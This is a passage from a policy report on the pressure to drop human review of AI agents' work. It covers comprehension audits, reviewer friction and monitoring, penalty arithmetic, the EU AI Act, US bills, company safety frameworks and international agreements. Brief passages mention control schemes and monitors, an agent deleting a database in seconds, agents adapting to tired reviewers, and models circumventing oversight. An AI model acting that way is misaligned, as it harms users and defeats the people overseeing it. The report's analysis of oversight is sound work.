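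An operator under that pressure could weaken the audits without abolishing them, by scheduling fewer or by pressing auditors to give conditional passes to teams they would otherwise have failed. Auditors have a reason to go along if the company pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and think the strongest protection is a requirement imposed from outside the company, with auditors the company doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes tests of what staff understand.

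The proposed pilot would show whether auditors agree with one another and how long the audits take. It wouldn't settle whether companies would tolerate the audits, because its results couldn't stop a release. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the company still wouldn't know whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy.

The prospect of an audit might nevertheless improve oversight. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Similarly, a researcher who might have to explain her agents' code in an audit has a reason to read it beforehand.

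They also argue that audits and control schemes complement each other. A control scheme makes a harmful action less likely to succeed but doesn't improve people's understanding. It is also software that somebody has to understand, and it may rely on people to review AI-written code. An audit could check whether that review is effective, but it can't stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. This division of labour is convincing, but it helps with voluntary delegation only if the auditors answer to someone other than the manager who wants the release. Otherwise that manager could drop both the audits and the control scheme.

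### Making review easier to do well

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the reviewer's job that might help reviewers improve after failing a test, since failing alone doesn't make them better. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, but it draws on research into how people work with automation and marks which ideas are new.

Some of the changes add deliberate friction, so that people think before they approve. A reviewer might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind. In a 2021 experiment cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI. Early evidence also suggests that users like these systems less, which gives companies that sell agents a reason not to build them.

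Friction adds time to every decision. If a reviewer answers 300 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each recording her own view, that takes 100 minutes. An operator that dropped checkpoints to save time would be unlikely to keep the friction unless it applied only to a few important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting what needs approval and letting people review related actions together, which would leave time for some friction.

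Other proposals involve monitoring the reviewers. Their attention may be slipping if they spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many, or if they stop taking longer over complicated ones. Organisations can also use planted errors here, and give a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Two new and untested ideas are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and to look for changes in an agent's writing as its reviewer tires, since the agent may be adapting to weak oversight.

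Most of this monitoring takes little effort, so an operator under pressure might well keep it but use the data to find slow reviewers instead of tired ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer whose manager wants to see five minutes per change can leave each change open for that long without reading it.

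The remaining proposals protect people's skills and attention. Staff would regularly do some of the work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Laboratory research on vigilance supports rest breaks. The case for unaided practice is less direct, resting largely on evidence that people lose skills they don't use, or never learn them in the first place. For the booking team, working by hand for half a day a week would take a tenth of each engineer's time, and the benefit might not appear until an emergency years later. A manager with a deadline would find this practice easy to postpone, and some staff might use AI anyway, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

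Unlike friction, breaks, rotations and planted errors don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing that she is tired, but a manager has to keep scheduling them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work, and that employers should drop targets for sheer output. The same reasoning applies to whoever controls the budget for the tests. A large company can give that job to someone who isn't responsible for releases, but a small firm like the booking team's may have no such person.

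## What can laws and agreements do about the pressure to delegate?

A manager who controls the budget for a test can cancel the test, and she has a reason to do so if her rivals don't test anyone. A law could weaken that reason by penalizing any firm that drops review. The penalty has to be larger when a firm gains more by dropping review or when the regulator is less likely to notice.

### How large a penalty has to be

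In the game between the two booking firms, each earned 1 more by dropping human review, whatever its rival did. Suppose a regulator now fines firms that drop review, and the fine costs such a firm 1.5 on average.

| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **First firm drops review** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first firm now earns more by keeping review, whether the second firm keeps it (3 instead of 2.5) or drops it (1 instead of 0.5). The same is true of the second firm, so both keep review and neither pays a fine.

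The 1.5 is the average fine per violation, including violations the regulator misses. If the regulator catches a quarter of violations, the fine has to be 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6, which is twice what a firm earns in a round when both firms keep review. If it catches three-quarters, a fine of 2 is enough. Better inspection can therefore replace larger fines, which is useful because a small firm may not be able to pay 6.

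A fine that is too small can be worse than none. If the fine averages 0.8, each firm still gains by dropping review, so both drop it and nobody reads the code. Each firm then ends up with 1.2, instead of the 2 it would have had without the fine.

The law's coverage also matters. If it binds only the first firm, that firm keeps review and earns 1, while its rival drops review and earns 4. Each earned 2 before the law, so the first firm has a good reason to lobby against it or move elsewhere.

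The fine also has to rise as AI gets faster, because a firm gains more by dropping review when review takes up most of the schedule. If the gain rises from 1 to 3, a regulator that catches a quarter of violations has to set the fine above 12 instead of above 4. A fixed statutory fine would gradually stop deterring firms.

So a law or a promise works only if it binds rivals, someone can check compliance, and violations bring consequences serious enough to deter them. Checking is probably the hardest part, because a firm can keep a reviewer who approves everything, an option the table leaves out. This costs very little and looks like review from the outside.

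### Article 14 and the rubber stamp

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the most prominent legal requirements for human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

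The Act's high-risk list includes decisions about public benefits, so Article 14 would cover the benefits office if it were in the EU. It probably wouldn't cover the booking team's coding agent or agents that do research inside an AI company.

The EU had planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

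Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output. Regulators can't easily observe whether someone is able to override a system. They can see that the organisation assigned and trained someone, but this is weak evidence of that ability. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has some interest in the problem being hard, but the clinicians' results support the point.

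Even an alert and skilled reviewer may not have enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. The benefits office's ten caseworkers have about 350 hours a week for 2,000 claims, or ten and a half minutes each. If a careful review takes half an hour, they need 1,000 hours. An inspector who checked only whether the caseworkers were trained and had the authority to say no would miss this shortage.

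Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, offers some evidence of what reviewers do when time runs short. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones a shortage by only 2.6 years, so Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review. Naito's analysis covers fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit, and its growth rates are assumptions. A company that runs its own agents already controls how much they submit, so a law could cap the number of changes that each reviewer may approve in a day. The cap would give reviewers time to read each change, but it wouldn't ensure that they do. Inspectors could check compliance from the company's logs, and the cap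 would slow every rival that the law covers.

Bauer expects that until the end of 2027, contracts will determine whether a capable person is behind an AI's work, if anything does. A provider could promise to compensate the client if its human backup fails. As with fines, if the client can prove only half the failures, the payment has to be twice the loss. Courts may not enforce a payment that large. Bauer reads US contract law as allowing no more than compensation. English law can allow more where a clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving professional skills as one. Insurers also began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, so some providers may not have the money to keep such a promise.

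### What US laws reach

The leading AI companies are mostly American, so US law will matter more than Article 14 for the handoff of AI research. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. California and New York have already passed such laws.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase describes active loss of control, so it doesn't apply when the company itself switches off an oversight mechanism.

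SB 53 could still affect delegation indirectly, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine. If a company promises in its framework that people will review certain work, it breaks the law by secretly dropping that review. But it can avoid making the promise, or publish an amended framework without it. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. If a violation had a one-in-four chance of being detected, the expected fine would be at most $250,000, and a frontier developer could probably earn more than that by releasing a model a day sooner. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

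California may go further. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated AI research. Under this requirement, the state would see how much of this research companies hand off to AI, but it wouldn't limit how much they can hand off.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills proposed by members of Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

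| Law or bill | Main duty | Does it reach delegation inside companies? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Only if the company's own framework does | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Only if the company's own framework does | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, outside evaluation and incident reports | Might reveal it, but sets no binding safety standards | Bill |
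| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Not directly, because approval applies to release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards, with government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the regulator sets levels of human oversight | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version would require model cards (summaries of what a model can do and how the developer tested it), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three bills. A company could presumably disclose that agents do nearly all of its safety review and still comply.

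Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence to release a model. This would do little to stop a company from letting its agents review one another's research before release, unless the government made approval depend on how the company had built the model.

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly covers delegation. It would require models to be tested before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The regulator could also order companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Pistillo and colleagues found in November that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much they have delegated to AI, and the SAFE draft goes further than those laws.

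However, the draft leaves the regulator to define "meaningful" oversight, and the regulator could end up counting approvals. With its own evaluators inside the companies, it could instead use seeded-flaw tests or comprehension audits to check whether staff would catch a mistake.

The delay is a more serious problem. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

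The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity. It suggests that, with about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could examine human review even without a new law, if their instructions include it.

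The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to define what counts as review. The booking engineer's check was worth 18 cents to her team but $1.80 to society. If the team had to pay for all of the harm, the check would be worth the full $1.80 to the team, well above its 50-cent cost.

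But the draft makes the model's developer liable, and the booking team only uses a model. The team's incentives would change only if the developer passed on the cost or demanded better supervision. Liability also requires an injury that someone can trace to an action, so it wouldn't help the benefits office, where the staff lose their skills while the AI gets 99% of its decisions right.

### What companies have promised

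Companies could act without waiting for Congress, and some have made commitments about human control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

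These duties fall on the model. They would help a manager who wants to stop an agent, but they wouldn't prevent her from removing an approval step to meet a deadline. A model that follows the code perfectly would accept the removal, because a human had decided on it.

In their safety frameworks, the leading companies say more about competition, mostly that their safeguards may depend on it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible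 Scaling Policy in February 2026, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These clauses make sense in the two-firm game, even if they read like excuses. A firm that keeps review while its rival drops it earns 1 and doesn't make the rival any safer. A promise to keep safeguards as long as others do is roughly the strategy that can sustain cooperation when firms compete repeatedly.

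As with the booking firms, though, rivals can't see whether anyone reads the code. A company that wrongly suspects its rival of dropping internal review could drop its own, and the rival could then do the same. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps a little, because rivals wouldn't have to guess. But the framework mainly covers safeguards against severe misuse and dangerous capabilities, and a gradual decline in code review might never count as a change OpenAI has to announce.

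A company can remove any penalty for breaking these commitments by revising the document, except where a law such as SB 53 enforces them. Companies also try to influence those laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

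### When every stockbroker had to keep a check

US stock markets once had a similar problem with speed. Some brokers let high-speed traders send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. Even the tiny fraction of a second a check took mattered to these traders, so a broker that insisted on checking could lose them to one that didn't. In 2009 the research firm Aite Group estimated that this unfiltered access accounted for 38% of US share trading.

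The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires every broker with access to an exchange to run automatic checks that block an order before it goes out if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker, not the customer, must control the checks. The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

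This rule is well designed by the standards of the penalty game. It binds all the brokers that compete for the same customers, so none can win business by skipping the checks. Inspectors can examine the software and the order records. The rule made it illegal for brokers to sell unfiltered access.

The rule didn't end accidents. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

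Knight's fine was much smaller than its loss, so the firm had a strong financial reason to be careful even without the penalty, yet it had no second reviewer. This suggests that penalties are better at keeping managers from knowingly dropping checks than at preventing dangers they don't notice. The number of accidents the rule has prevented is also hard to estimate, because brokers seldom publicise the ones their checks stop.

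The SEC's rule is a better precedent for automated monitors than for human review. It requires software that checks every order and an executive who is responsible for that software, but nobody has to approve individual trades, which happen too fast for people to review. A similar law could stop AI companies from running agents unmonitored. But at Knight, people didn't read the warnings the software produced, and the rule offers no easy way to make sure they do.

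### Agreements between countries

A national law does not stop foreign competitors from dropping review, and governments face the same pressure in military competition. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

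The compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text or penalty. Disclosure and independent checks would help countries see whether others were complying. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. If other countries also wait for the principles, no company will have to change anything in the meantime.

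The United States and China have made statements about human control of AI but have put little in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" and gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, 2026).

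A narrower promise has a written precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. That decision is fairly easy to reserve for a person because it is so rare. An army that uses AI to pick hundreds of targets a day is more like the benefits office, and an officer who approves each target in a few seconds has only a formal role in the decision.

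A signed treaty would still be difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear agreements relied on physical measurements. Under one treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. AI has no equivalent measurement. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a command system has an approval button, but they would need something like a seeded-flaw test to find out whether the officer thinks before pressing it, and no army is likely to let a rival run one.

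Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that countries could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. According to Axios, the US and China announced two such measures in September 2026, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but they would do less about the pressure to delegate, because either side could attend every meeting and still automate faster than the other.

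### The case against mandates

Some people who want oversight to work object to making it mandatory. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was too early to require particular ways of supervising agents, such as approving every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions. But the poor results of manual approval support its argument, and a law requiring people to approve commands by hand might have held back a monitor that did much better.

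The argument is weaker outside software. Anthropic based it on how experienced programmers use Claude Code, and it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output and review it before release. A caseworker can't test a disability decision the way a programmer tests code, and in fields outside software, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

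Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. This is close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires, since it doesn't make anyone approve every action either. Under both standards, it is harder to check whether people could intervene than whether they approved an action, and a company can easily claim that they could.

Mandatory approval also slows work down, even if the approver isn't paying attention. Luuk (2026) simulates this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, where agents make progress by testing ideas and a much more intelligent agent wastes less time on bad ones. In a purely digital setting, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because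 both agents had to wait equally long at those steps.

Luuk sees this as a reason to have such steps, because they keep a very capable system from racing ahead of everyone else. But they also delay useful work, so if the capable agent is looking for a drug, patients wait longer for it. The simulation doesn't weigh that delay against the danger. It also treats authorisation only as a delay, so it provides no evidence that the people granting it would catch anything.

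Human review can also make results worse. Suppose a law required the benefits office to decide a tenth of its claims without AI so that its staff kept their skills. At 25 claims a week each, eight of the ten caseworkers would spend all their time on those 200 claims. If people get 95% right and the AI gets 99%, the office would also make eight more wrong decisions a week. It could avoid most of these by comparing each decision with the AI's before sending it out, and the caseworkers would learn from the disagreements. But it would have to hire people to sign the other 1,800 claims, and taxpayers might reasonably question whether that was worth the money.

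A required reviewer may also be blamed for errors she could not prevent. Naito mentions Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who absorbs responsibility for an automated system without having real control over it. If the law says that a caseworker oversees 200 decisions a week, the office can hold her responsible for the wrong ones, even though it never gave her time to find them. Such a mandate could protect the organisation more than the claimants.

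These objections are strong against requiring a person at every step, but weaker against a rule that sets a minimum result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. For example, a rule could require reviewers to catch a certain share of the flaws planted in high-stakes work, and a firm could meet it with fewer approvals, better tools or slower agents. The regulator would have to choose the flaws itself or appoint someone independent to do it, since a firm could make its own test easy.
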